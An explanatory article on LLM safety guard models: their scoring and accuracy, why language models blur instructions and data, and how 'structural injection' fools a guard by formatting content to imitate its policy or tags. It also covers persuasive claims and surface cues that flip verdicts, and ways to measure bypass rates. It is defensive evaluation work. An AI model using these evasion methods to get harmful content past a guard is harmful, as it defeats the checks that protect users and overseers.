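# Structural injection in LLM guard models: why it works and how bypasses are measured

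## What a guard model is and how it reaches a verdict

A guard model, or guard, is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe before an application acts on it. Developers put guards around chatbots and software agents to stop, for example, a request for bomb-making instructions from reaching the main model, or an answer containing someone's medical records from reaching the user. The guard receives a piece of untrusted text (the content) and rules about what to look for (the policy), and returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe. In a structural injection attack, the attacker lays out the content to imitate the guard's own prompt, so that the guard mistakes which text it should judge or which rule it should apply. Both the attack and the attempts to measure it depend on how the guard reaches its verdict.

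### Where guards sit in an application

An input guard reads the user's message before the main model does. If it flags the message, the application usually returns a refusal and the main model never runs. If it clears the message, the main model answers. An output guard reads that answer before the user sees it, and if it flags the answer, the application normally withholds or replaces it. The developer decides what happens after a flag, since the guard only produces the verdict.

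Input and output guards catch different failures. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by a company that tests AI models, describes an image or video generator that receives a harmless prompt and still produces an inappropriate picture. An input guard has nothing to flag in that case, but it can stop a bad request before the main model runs, which saves computation. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for a guard released in 2025, gives an advantage of output guards: the main model may respond safely to a bad request, so nothing needs to be blocked. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

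Running a guard takes time. An application can often run an input check alongside the main model, but an output check may force it to hold back text that it would otherwise show word by word. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes how the company handles this delay with Safety Reasoner, a slow internal guard. Smaller, faster classifiers choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, and in some circumstances it runs in the background while the user already has the answer, and OpenAI can intervene afterwards. In a system like this, some content passes without the strongest guard reading it.

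### From content to verdict

Language-model guards in their present form date from December 2023, when *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described Meta's first one. The moderation services of the time, such as Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, each enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI system answers. Inan and colleagues wrote the whole moderation task as an instruction to a language model. The instruction had four parts: the guidelines, whether the guard was to judge the user or the AI system, the conversation, and the required answer format.

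To obtain a verdict, ordinary software first assembles a prompt by inserting the policy and the content into a template, then passes it to the guard. Llama Guard 4 has two versions of the template, one for judging user input and one for judging the main model's output. When the guard judges a user's message, the developer must leave out the reply. A prompt for judging a reply includes both messages because the user's question supplies context, but it instructs the guard to judge only the last message. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also notes that the tags separating these sections are normal text, not special tokens. This largely explains why a guard can mistake content for other parts of the prompt.

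Next, a tokenizer splits the assembled prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The guard processes the entire sequence, policy and content together, in one forward pass, which is a single run through all the model's layers. This produces a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. The simplest guards need only the logits of their two possible answers, whereas a chatbot would pick a token and continue writing.

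Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, the technical report on a guard from the French company Mistral, give the calculation for a guard that answers yes or no. They take the exponential of the logit for "yes" and divide it by the sum of the exponentials for "yes" and "no". Dividing top and bottom by the same quantity gives an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(z_yes - z_no)))

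Here z_yes and z_no are the two logits, and the score depends only on the gap between them, z_yes - z_no. If the guard produces 2.4 for "yes" and -1.5 for "no", the gap is 3.9. Since exp(-3.9) is about 0.02, the guard's score for the text is 1 divided by 1.02, or about 0.98. A gap of zero would give 0.5, and a gap of -3.9 would give 0.02.

The application then compares the score with a threshold, the value at which it stops the content. Shieldstral's developers use 0.5, so a text that scores 0.98 is flagged. A developer who wanted to interrupt users less might set the threshold at 0.99, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.6, and the same text would pass. With the threshold at 0.5, the text that scores 0.98 passes only if its gap falls by more than about 3.9, whereas a text that scores 0.6 has a gap of 0.4 and needs only about a tenth of that drop.

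"Yes" means "unsafe" only when the question asks about harm, and some questions in Shieldstral's training data ask the reverse, such as whether an image is safe from violence. The formula compares "yes" with "no" and ignores every other token, so the score doesn't show how likely either answer was. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's announcement, calls the score calibrated. Strictly, that means about 98 of every 100 texts that score 0.98 should be unsafe. Guard developers mostly publish accuracy at a single threshold, which cannot show whether this holds.

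Other guards return a word. Llama Guard begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". Each word was a single token in the original model's vocabulary, so Inan and colleagues could use the probability of that first token as a score. An application that simply takes the more likely of the two words is in effect using a threshold of one half.

### How the main designs differ

Llama Guard 4 uses a list of 14 hazard categories. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, and range from violent crime to misinformation about elections. Meta added the fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters. The model has 12 billion parameters and names the violated categories when it flags something. Calvi and colleagues class it as not adaptive, meaning that Meta did not design the policy to change between uses. However, Meta tells developers that they can rewrite the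 category descriptions in the prompt to suit their own case. Both can be true, because the descriptions are easy to change but Meta trained the model on its own list of hazards and publishes accuracy figures for that list.

Developers train guards to depend on the list of categories in the prompt. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took harmful examples, deleted the violated categories from the prompt, and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to label harmful text "safe" whenever the policy in the prompt did not cover the harm. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another guard that receives its policy with each request, says that risks outside the active policy may still be labeled "safe". A "safe" verdict therefore means only that the guard found no violation of the policy it was given, and the text may still be harmful.

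OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, has no standard list. The developer writes a policy and supplies it as the system prompt, which is the part of the input reserved for the operator's instructions. The content to be judged goes in the user's message. The guard writes out its reasoning before it answers. The formula above does not apply directly, because the probability of the final label now depends on that reasoning. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. It also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than reasoning from a policy, and that the method is too slow and expensive to run easily on everything a platform carries.

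Like gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral applies a policy written by the developer, but it answers without reasoning first. Each request contains a general instruction (how strict to be, for what kind of product), one yes/no question, and a document, which is the content to be judged. A fixed system message explains the task. The instruction, question and document all go in the user message, so the policy and the untrusted text are closer together than in gpt-oss-safeguard. The model has 3 billion parameters and answers with one token. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends asking about one policy at a time, or listing several categories in the instruction and asking one broad question.

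To make a small model's answer depend on the question, Calvi and colleagues trained it on pairs in which the same text gets "yes" under one question and "no" under a question about a related kind of harm. Before any safety training, the underlying model never answered "yes" to a violation on their validation set. Training on public data raised its F1, a combined accuracy measure explained below, to 61.1%, and adding the paired examples raised it to 84.4%. On a separate test of unfamiliar policies, the finished guard scored 91.3%, against 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. Mistral built that test using one language model to write the examples and another to check them, so it measures agreement with model-made labels.

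Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has two versions. The generative version resembles Llama Guard but adds a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Developers can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which works as a coarse threshold. The other version, Qwen3Guard Stream, monitors an answer while the main model is still writing it. Stream uses two small classification layers at the end of the network rather than writing a verdict as text (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). One layer classifies the user's prompt, and the other classifies each token of the answer as it appears. To avoid false alarms from a single token, Stream flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

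Training such a guard requires labels marking where the harm in an answer begins, and since no large set of these existed, the Qwen Team produced them automatically. Several language models generated continuations for each opening stretch of a harmful answer. A stretch counted as unsafe if the generative Qwen3Guard flagged at least 85% of its continuations and a second model classified the stretch itself as unsafe. The last token of the shortest stretch that met both conditions became the boundary. Stream therefore inherits some of the generative version's judgment, including its errors. Its F1 score is about two points lower than that of the generative version, which sees the whole text. In 813 answers where human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence, Stream's first flag fell inside that sentence nearly 86% of the time. The reasoning that some models write out before answering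 is messier. In 569 samples containing such reasoning, Stream caught the unsafe content within its first 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

### How accurate guards are without an attack

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. Over-refusal is the second kind of error as users experience it: the application turns away a harmless request because the guard objected to it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together, and raising it lowers both, so neither figure means much alone. Many developers report F1 instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

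F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is convenient for ranking guards, but it doesn't show whether a guard more often misses harmful content or flags harmless content. A clinic and a social network could therefore prefer different guards even if both guards have the same F1.

Meta is unusual in publishing recall and false-positive rates as well as F1. On its in-house test of output filtering, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English text. Across seven other languages, recall was 43%, the false-positive rate 3% and F1 51%, so the guard missed more than half of the harmful answers even though no one was trying to fool it.

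Because harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, a guard with an 11% false-positive rate can flag more safe prompts than harmful ones. In ToxicChat, a test set of real prompts that users sent to a public chatbot, about 7% are toxic. If Meta's English rates held for 1,000 prompts in that proportion, the guard would flag 48 of the 70 harmful prompts and 102 of the 930 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be on safe prompts. This is only an illustration, because Meta measured its rates on different material.

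The broadest current set of figures comes from Mistral, which tested Shieldstral and its competitors on public datasets. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written items, HarmBench collects clearly harmful requests, BeaverTails contains answers for the guard model to judge, and OpenAI Moderation was published by OpenAI in 2022 with its own labels. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

| Test set | Shieldstral 3B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard 8B | Llama Guard 4 12B |
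|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 74.3 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 51.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 99.4 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 97.9 |
| WildGuardTest, answers | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 66.8 |
| BeaverTails, answers | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 69.8 |

Detecting blatantly harmful requests is nearly a solved problem. On more varied material, the three stronger guards mostly score between 75 and 88, and Llama Guard 4 scores well below them. Mistral reports the same average, 84.9%, for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b across all its text tests.

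Mistral had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product against others, but its raw numbers are close to those of other developers where both measured the same thing. On ToxicChat, OpenAI reports 79.9% for its 20-billion-parameter model, and Mistral measured 79.8%. The Qwen Team reports 51.3% for Llama Guard 4 on the same test, and Mistral measured 51.0%. The developers' scoring choices make a bigger difference. Mistral averages Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, which yields the 75.6% on ToxicChat in the table, although the Qwen Team measured 82.8% in loose mode alone. The Qwen Team picks the better mode for each test set, which gives its 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0% on English prompts. But anyone deploying the guard has to choose one mode, and the team's own figures for either mode alone average about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% it reports for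 PolyGuard, an older competitor.

Scores swing between modes because the test sets use different definitions of harmful content, which no guard can fix. On Aegis, which has strict labels, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat the order reverses, with 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. Some of the apparent error in the table therefore comes from a guard applying one reasonable policy to labels that reflect another. Meta gives this as its reason for publishing no comparison with competitors. The argument has merit, but leaving out the comparison also helps Meta, because Llama Guard 4 would lose on its rivals' figures.

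Scores are far lower on OpenAI's internal test, and the scoring rule accounts for much of the difference. The test supplies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the guard matches the reference labels on all of them. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the 20-billion version 43.6%, about level with the far larger GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%. OpenAI's unreleased Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders cannot convert these scores into accuracy per policy.

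Companies that build guards produced all of these numbers. The one comparison here by an organisation that does not sell a guard is from Artificial Analysis, which ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards were among the models tested. Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent and prints the prompts it used. Each guard classified the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. XSTest is designed to test for over-refusal, and 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless but contain words that often appear in dangerous requests. For guards that need a policy, Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one for each type and used it unchanged on all three sets, which is closer to how a developer would work than choosing the best setting afterwards. It tested only prompts and left the slots for answers empty, so for output guards we still have to rely on the guard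 makers' own figures.

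## Why a guard can confuse its own prompt with the text it judges

Older software had a similar problem, which engineers largely solved by building in a boundary between instructions and data. When a website looks up a customer, it sends the database a command containing the customer's name. If the site pastes the name straight into the command, a visitor can type a command in place of a name, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out what the command does before the name is filled in. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then has no way to read the input as an instruction. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points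 out that processors have an equivalent protection. The operating system can mark a region of memory as not executable, and the processor will refuse to run anything stored there.

A language model has no built-in mark separating instructions from data. It receives the policy and the content as one sequence of tokens and runs the same calculations over all of it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, has warned developers not to expect a fix like the one that worked for SQL injection in databases. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current remedies as attempts to overlay the ideas of instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's view that prompt injection attacks may never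 be "totally mitigated".

The NCSC is right that the input contains no built-in distinction, but current models clearly learn something like one. For a guard, the important questions are how reliable that learned distinction is and which features of the text it depends on.

### Labels, control tokens and trained roles

The simplest way to mark off part of a prompt is with a plain-text label, such as a heading or a pair of tags around the content. Llama Guard 4 uses section tags of this kind. The tokenizer produces the same tokens from a label whether the developer or a user typed it, so the label can't be used to establish who wrote the text around it, and it works only as long as nobody imitates it.

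A reserved control token is a vocabulary entry that stands for a marker rather than for ordinary text. Chat models use these tokens to show where a system message or a user's turn begins. The template inserts them, and a correctly configured tokenizer never produces one from text that a user typed. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes modern role tags as something that software inserts and users cannot control. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) calls the same markers forgeable because they belong to the shared vocabulary like any other token. Each description fits some applications, depending on how the software handles a marker's characters when they appear in user text. If it handles them properly, only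 the application can write a genuine marker. Even then, the model may disregard the marker or respond to something that only resembles it.

Training can teach a model to give these markers some weight. Developers show the model many examples in which the system message outranks the user and a retrieved web page serves only as information. The model then tends to treat roles the same way in new inputs. Developers can measure this tendency on test cases, but they cannot guarantee it for an input unlike those in training. Of the guards described earlier, gpt-oss-safeguard can use this training because it receives its policy and the content it judges in different roles. Shieldstral receives both in a single user message, so it has only the message's layout to tell them apart.

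Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, measured how much markers help when there is no attack. They built 300 requests in which a user asks a chatbot to edit a pasted text and then adds a casual remark underneath, such as one about having slept badly. The user knows that the remark is not part of the text, but the model receives both as one block. They counted how often the model worked the remark into the edited version. They also ran each request without the remark and ignored anything that also appeared there, since the model would have written it anyway.

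The table gives the share of requests, in percent, in which six of their 20 models made this mistake.

| Model | Line break only | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.1 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
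| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |

With only a line break, every model sometimes made the mistake, and the worst made it in two thirds of cases. An extra blank line did not significantly reduce any model's errors. Markers significantly reduced errors in 19 of the 20 models. Even with markers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B still failed in a sixth to a quarter of cases. These two results are especially relevant because OpenAI and the Qwen Team built guards from those model families.

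The results look much better in the last column, where the prompt explained what the markers meant. Ten of the 20 models, including all three of the most advanced, made no detectable mistakes. However, zero errors in about 300 attempts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 1%, and the scoring method can miss a remark that the model has thoroughly reworded. The test was also easy because each marker contained a short code that appeared nowhere in the pasted text, and the remarks were not disguised. A guard has to keep its prompt separate from content that may come from someone who wants it to fail.

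### How to measure separation

Zverev and colleagues set out to define what it would mean for a model to keep instructions and data apart. They treat the model as a function, g, that takes an instruction and some data and returns a probability for every possible answer. Suppose we have a task s, a piece of data d, and a short extra request x, which they call the probe. We put the probe in the data, then put it in the instruction instead, and compare the results:

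separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D can be any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average covers many combinations of task, data and probe. If a model just joined its two inputs, it would give the same answers whichever input contained the probe, and its separation would be zero. If it never acted on requests in the data, it would answer the probe when it appeared in the task but only process it when it appeared in the data, so the two distributions would be far apart.

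Nobody can calculate this score directly for a chatbot, because there are far too many possible answers and many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a single word, the witness, that almost always appears if the model carries out the probe and almost never appears otherwise. In their example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text. The data is a sentence about a product launch that left customers indifferent, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The witness is "murder", which a model will almost certainly write if it answers the question about crows but is very unlikely to write if it classifies the whole passage as negative.

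The practical version of the score needs only the model's written answers:

separation = (cases where the witness appears with the probe in the instruction but not with the probe in the data) / (cases where the witness appears with the probe in the instruction)

Suppose a test has 100 items. The witness appears in the answers to 80 of them when the probe is in the instruction, and to 32 of those 80 when the probe is in the data. The model ignored the probe as data in the other 48, so its separation score is 48/80, or 0.60. The score excludes the 20 items in which the model failed to answer the probe even as an instruction, because they don't show whether it would have ignored the probe as data.

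Leaving those items out is sensible, but it lets a poor model get a good score. Zverev and colleagues also report utility, the share of all items in which the model answers the probe when it should. In the example, utility is 80/100, or 0.80. With a carefully chosen prompt, Gemma-2B, a small model in their tests, reached a separation of 92.4% but a utility of only 15.3%, because it rarely obeyed requests in either the data or the instruction.

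The SEP test set has 9,160 items built from 100 handwritten pairs of probe and witness. Each probe appears at random at the beginning or end of the text, so that a model's preference for one position does not decide the result. The nine models tested in 2024 scored between 13% and 73% without special prompting. Newer models have long since replaced them, but GPT-4's result is still a useful warning, because its score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% with a better prompt template. A separation score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and a developer who changes a guard's template cannot assume that an earlier score still holds.

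Newer results do not give a clean update. *ASIDE* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports separation scores 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher after a change to the models' architecture, but the models at either end of that range, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are also old. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, used SEP with a much more recent model, Qwen3.6-27B. They found the search for witness words unreliable. A model might, for example, mention the answer to a stray question while explaining that it will not act on the question. Peng and colleagues therefore used the witness only to select candidates. They then had two language models each judge every candidate three times, and counted a success only if all six judgments agreed.

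By that stricter standard, the unprotected Qwen model acted on requests planted in its data in 99.4% of items. Peng and colleagues tried six versions of each item and counted the item if any version worked, so this figure does not imply a separation score of 0.6%. If each version had worked 57% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the six would have worked in 99.4% of items. The versions are surely not independent, so we cannot calculate the real single-attempt rate from this result. Still, the result shows that a capable model from 2026, without dedicated training, acts on requests in its data very often.

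All of these tests used models that write free text. A guard that answers only "yes" or "no" cannot produce the word "murder", so the witness method does not carry over. But the original definition becomes easier to use, because with two possible answers D can be the difference between two probabilities. For example, suppose the text is a harmless one about chess, and we add a rule that chess is a forbidden topic. With the rule in the policy, a good guard might give the text a score of 0.95. With the same sentence in the content, the score should stay low, say at 0.10, which gives a separation of 0.85. If the score rises to 0.90, the separation is only 0.05, and the guard is treating a sentence in the content as part of its policy.

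### Whether shared embeddings make confusion unavoidable

Pant and colleagues try to prove that no amount of training can close the gap completely. Their argument starts with the model's first step, which replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The model uses one embedding table for the whole input, so the word "write" gets the same numbers in the policy as in the content. Instructions share most of their words with ordinary text. Depending on the tokenizer, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in 50,000 user messages.

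They then ask how well even an ideal detector could tell trusted text from untrusted text using only what the model holds internally. If both kinds are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

P(error) = ½ × (1 - TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the internal states that the two kinds of text produce. It is 1 if the two sets of states never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. Any overlap leaves some error, even for an ideal detector, which is wrong 5% of the time at a TV of 0.9 and 1% of the time at 0.98.

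The model then applies attention, which lets each position in the sequence draw on information from other positions, so the untrusted text affects the state from which the model computes its answer. According to Pant and colleagues, training cannot fully control that effect, because developers can train on only a finite number of examples, while anyone can reword or re-encode the same message in unlimited ways. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means.

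Pant and colleagues prove that the policy and the content overlap in their raw embeddings, but they only assume that the overlap persists in the later states, which determine the answer. This assumption is the weak point of the argument, because later layers combine each word with its surroundings. The word "bank" also has a single embedding, yet models easily distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. In the same way, the word "write" can start from identical numbers in the policy and in the content and end up in quite different internal states.

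To support their claim, Pant and colleagues ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B and calculated how different the internal states were at several depths. The difference rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They emphasise the later decline, but the last value is still well above the first, so context made the two kinds of text easier to tell apart. The figures also cannot show that the states overlap, because the measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two groups as wholes, and two groups that never coincide can still score well below the maximum. The figures cannot show that the model recognised who had written what either, since system prompts and user messages are about different things, and some or all of the difference could come from their subject matter.

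A more basic objection is that the property in the theorem is not quite the separation of instructions from data.

Pant and colleagues require a model to treat two texts alike if they mean the same thing. This requirement doesn't test whether a guard confuses its own prompt with the text it judges. A guard that obeyed every command in that text, however the attacker worded it, would meet the requirement perfectly, while one that missed a threat because of odd spelling would violate it without any such confusion.

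The proof also equates the lack of a guarantee with failure. A model that has answered a finite set of examples correctly isn't guaranteed to answer the next one correctly, but it still may. In the researchers' own trial, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attacks, although the attacks changed the length and wording of some replies.

Nothing in the usual architecture enforces the boundary between a guard's prompt and the text it judges, so confidence in a guard has to come from testing, which never covers every input. The guard must attend to the text to reach a useful verdict. The text should affect that verdict only as evidence of harm, but the architecture cannot limit its influence to that.

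### How models infer the source of a text

If context can separate instructions from data, it matters which features of the context make that possible. Ye and colleagues studied this with role probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. (The probes in SEP are requests, not classifiers.) The five roles were system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output, such as web search results.

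Ye and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in each of the five kinds of tag. Because the words were identical, the classifier could distinguish the roles only by the effect of the tags. Real conversations would not work as training data because users' messages both carry user tags and sound like users, so the classifier could learn either feature.

They then applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b as it processed a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the passages of private reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. With all tags removed, the figure was 83%. When the whole conversation was put inside user tags, the passages still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%, so the way they were written outweighed the tags around them.

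A broader test gave a similar result. Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output and tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The messages still registered as user text at 76% to 88%, and as tool output at 20% at most. Text also registered less as system text the further into the input it appeared, and adding more system tags made no difference. That could be a problem for a guard with a long policy in its system prompt, although none of the four models was a guard.

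The probes learned to recognise the tags, so the tags must leave a trace in the model, but the style of the text outweighs them when it points to a different role. A probe is a simple linear classifier, so it may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and its reading is only an indirect measure of what the model will do. Ye and colleagues partly answer this second concern by showing that the more strongly a text registered as a trusted role, the more often the models acted on it.

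Panthi and colleagues found compatible evidence without looking at internal states. When they replaced the casual remark with one that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment beneath a piece of code, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the remark as part of the pasted text in 56% of cases instead of 19%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 65% instead of 32%. The increase was significant in 17 of the 20 models. The new remarks differed in meaning as well as style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of style. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that models judge where a text belongs partly by what it resembles.

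These results also suggest another reading of Pant and colleagues' measurement. The internal states of system prompts and user messages may move apart because the two sound different. Separation by style works well on ordinary traffic, where instructions usually sound like instructions, but it is much less reliable when someone deliberately chooses the style of a text.

### Three ways a verdict goes wrong

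Unlike the chat models in these experiments, a guard has one narrow task, and its training might make it better at treating the content only as text to judge. This depends on how often the training data include content that looks like a prompt. Some of the training described earlier could increase the risk. Llama Guard and Shieldstral were both trained to base their answers on the policy. They need that sensitivity to follow a developer's rules, but it also means that a mistake about which words are the policy can change the verdict completely.

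This mistake can happen without an attacker. For example, if a teacher asks a chatbot to proofread a school's rules on bullying, the input guard receives a set of rules inside the text it has to judge.

A guard can wrongly clear harmful content for at least three reasons. One is suggestibility, in which the guard judges the right text under the right policy but gives weight to a claim in the content that the content is harmless, or to a request for a favourable verdict. This does not require any confusion about the layout. A human moderator who believed a false excuse would make the same kind of error.

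In a structural injection, the guard confuses its own prompt with the text it is supposed to judge, so it evaluates the wrong text or applies the wrong rule. Its verdict can still be correct for the text and rule it used. Making the guard better at recognizing content about weapons or fraud would not help, because the error is not in how it classifies harm.

A guard can also rely on a surface cue, a feature that happened to go with one label in its training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some guards had learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, even in harmful answers. This shortcut usually gives the right label. Relying on it is a different error from accepting a claim in the content or mistaking the content for the guard's prompt.

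All three errors look the same in the score. The harmful text in the earlier example had a score of 0.98 and a gap of 3.9 between the two logits. If something added to the text reduces that gap by 4.5, to -0.6, the score falls to about 0.35 and the guard clears the text at a threshold of 0.5. Persuasion, a misread layout or a surface cue could each cause that drop, so an experimenter has to change the layout, the claims and the wording separately to find out which one did.

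The remedy depends on the cause. More varied training examples can reduce a guard's reliance on a surface cue, but they may not help a guard that cannot tell where its policy ends. Stricter separation of policy and content would help in that case, but would do little for a guard that correctly identifies the content and then treats its claims as true.

In practice the categories can overlap. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a guard may treat text as part of its prompt because of the text's style alone, even if the text copies no tags. If a passage written like a policy changes the guard's verdict, the guard may have treated it as the policy, or it may have treated it as content and been swayed by it. The verdict alone doesn't show which happened, and even a probe of the guard's internal states would show only which role the passage resembled.

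## How a bypass rate is defined and calculated

Whatever makes a guard change its verdict, an experimenter can count how often it happens. The guard judges each harmful item twice, once in the clean condition (with nothing added) and once under attack, and the experimenter records both verdicts. The bypass rate, B, is

B = (items flagged clean and cleared under attack) / (items flagged clean)

If a guard flags 90 of 100 harmful items in the clean condition and clears 45 of those 90 under attack, B is 45/90, or 50%. The 45 include any verdicts that changed by chance, since a guard sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input.

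### Harmful items the guard already misses

The formula leaves out the ten harmful items that the guard cleared without an attack. An attacker could have sent those unchanged, so counting them would credit the attack with the guard's ordinary mistakes. But because B leaves them out, it doesn't show how much harmful content gets through altogether. That figure is the total miss rate, M:

M = (1 - r) + rB

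r is the guard's recall in the clean condition. The first term is the share of harmful items that the guard misses without the attack, and the second is the share that the attack adds.

A guard with a clean recall of 0.28 and a bypass rate of 0.20 misses 72 of 100 harmful items without an attack. The attack gets about six more past it, so it misses about 78% in total. A guard with a clean recall of 0.90 and a bypass rate of 0.50 misses 10 items without an attack and 45 more under attack, or 55% in total. Comparing only bypass rates would favor the first guard, even though it misses far more harmful items under attack.

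In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 935 harmful prompts. The share flagged ranged from 4.5% for a community-made version of Llama Guard to 82% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Most of these prompts were already attempts to get around safety measures, so the percentages don't measure recall on clean prompts. If they did, the bypass rate would be calculated from 42 flagged prompts for the weakest guard and 767 for the strongest.

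Those 42 items would also be an unusual sample, because a guard that flags so little probably flags only the most blatant material, which may be the hardest to disguise. Its bypass rate could then be low even if the guard is no more resistant to attack than others.

The formula for M assumes that a guard keeps missing whatever it missed before, which isn't always true. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested guards on 50 harmful answers, first as they were and then with harmless text added. ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, missed 25 of the original answers but only 14 after one kind of addition. If g is the share of clean misses that the guard flags under attack, the full formula is

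M = (1 - r)(1 - g) + rB

Eiras and colleagues published totals for each condition, which only narrow B to a range. The last column of this table gives the bypass rates compatible with those totals.

| Guard and added text | Missed clean, of 50 | Missed with added text, of 50 | Possible bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, first kind | 2 | 14 | 25–29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, first kind | 25 | 45 | 80–100% |
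| ShieldGemma 9B, second kind | 25 | 14 | 0–56% |
| WildGuard, first kind | 1 | 50 | 100% |

In the third row, the added text may have made ShieldGemma catch 11 more answers and miss no new ones. Or it may have made ShieldGemma catch all 25 answers it had missed and clear 14 it had flagged. Knowing which happened requires both verdicts for each item. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the best clean result of the guards tested but missed every harmful answer once the text was added, so good clean recall does not predict a low bypass rate.

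Other researchers divide by different totals. *SoK* (2025), a survey that also proposes a way to evaluate guards, defines a "pass guardrail rate" as the share of all jailbreak attempts that the guard classifies as safe. Its "attack success rate" is the share of all attempts that pass the guard and also draw a harmful response from the main model. Suppose a guard flags 60 of 100 harmful items without the attack. With the attack, it clears 15 of those 60 and still clears the other 40. B is 15/60, or 25%, but the pass guardrail rate is 55/100, or 55%. If the main model gives a harmful answer to 22 of the 55 items that pass, the attack success rate is 22/100, or 22%.

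### What counts as a flag

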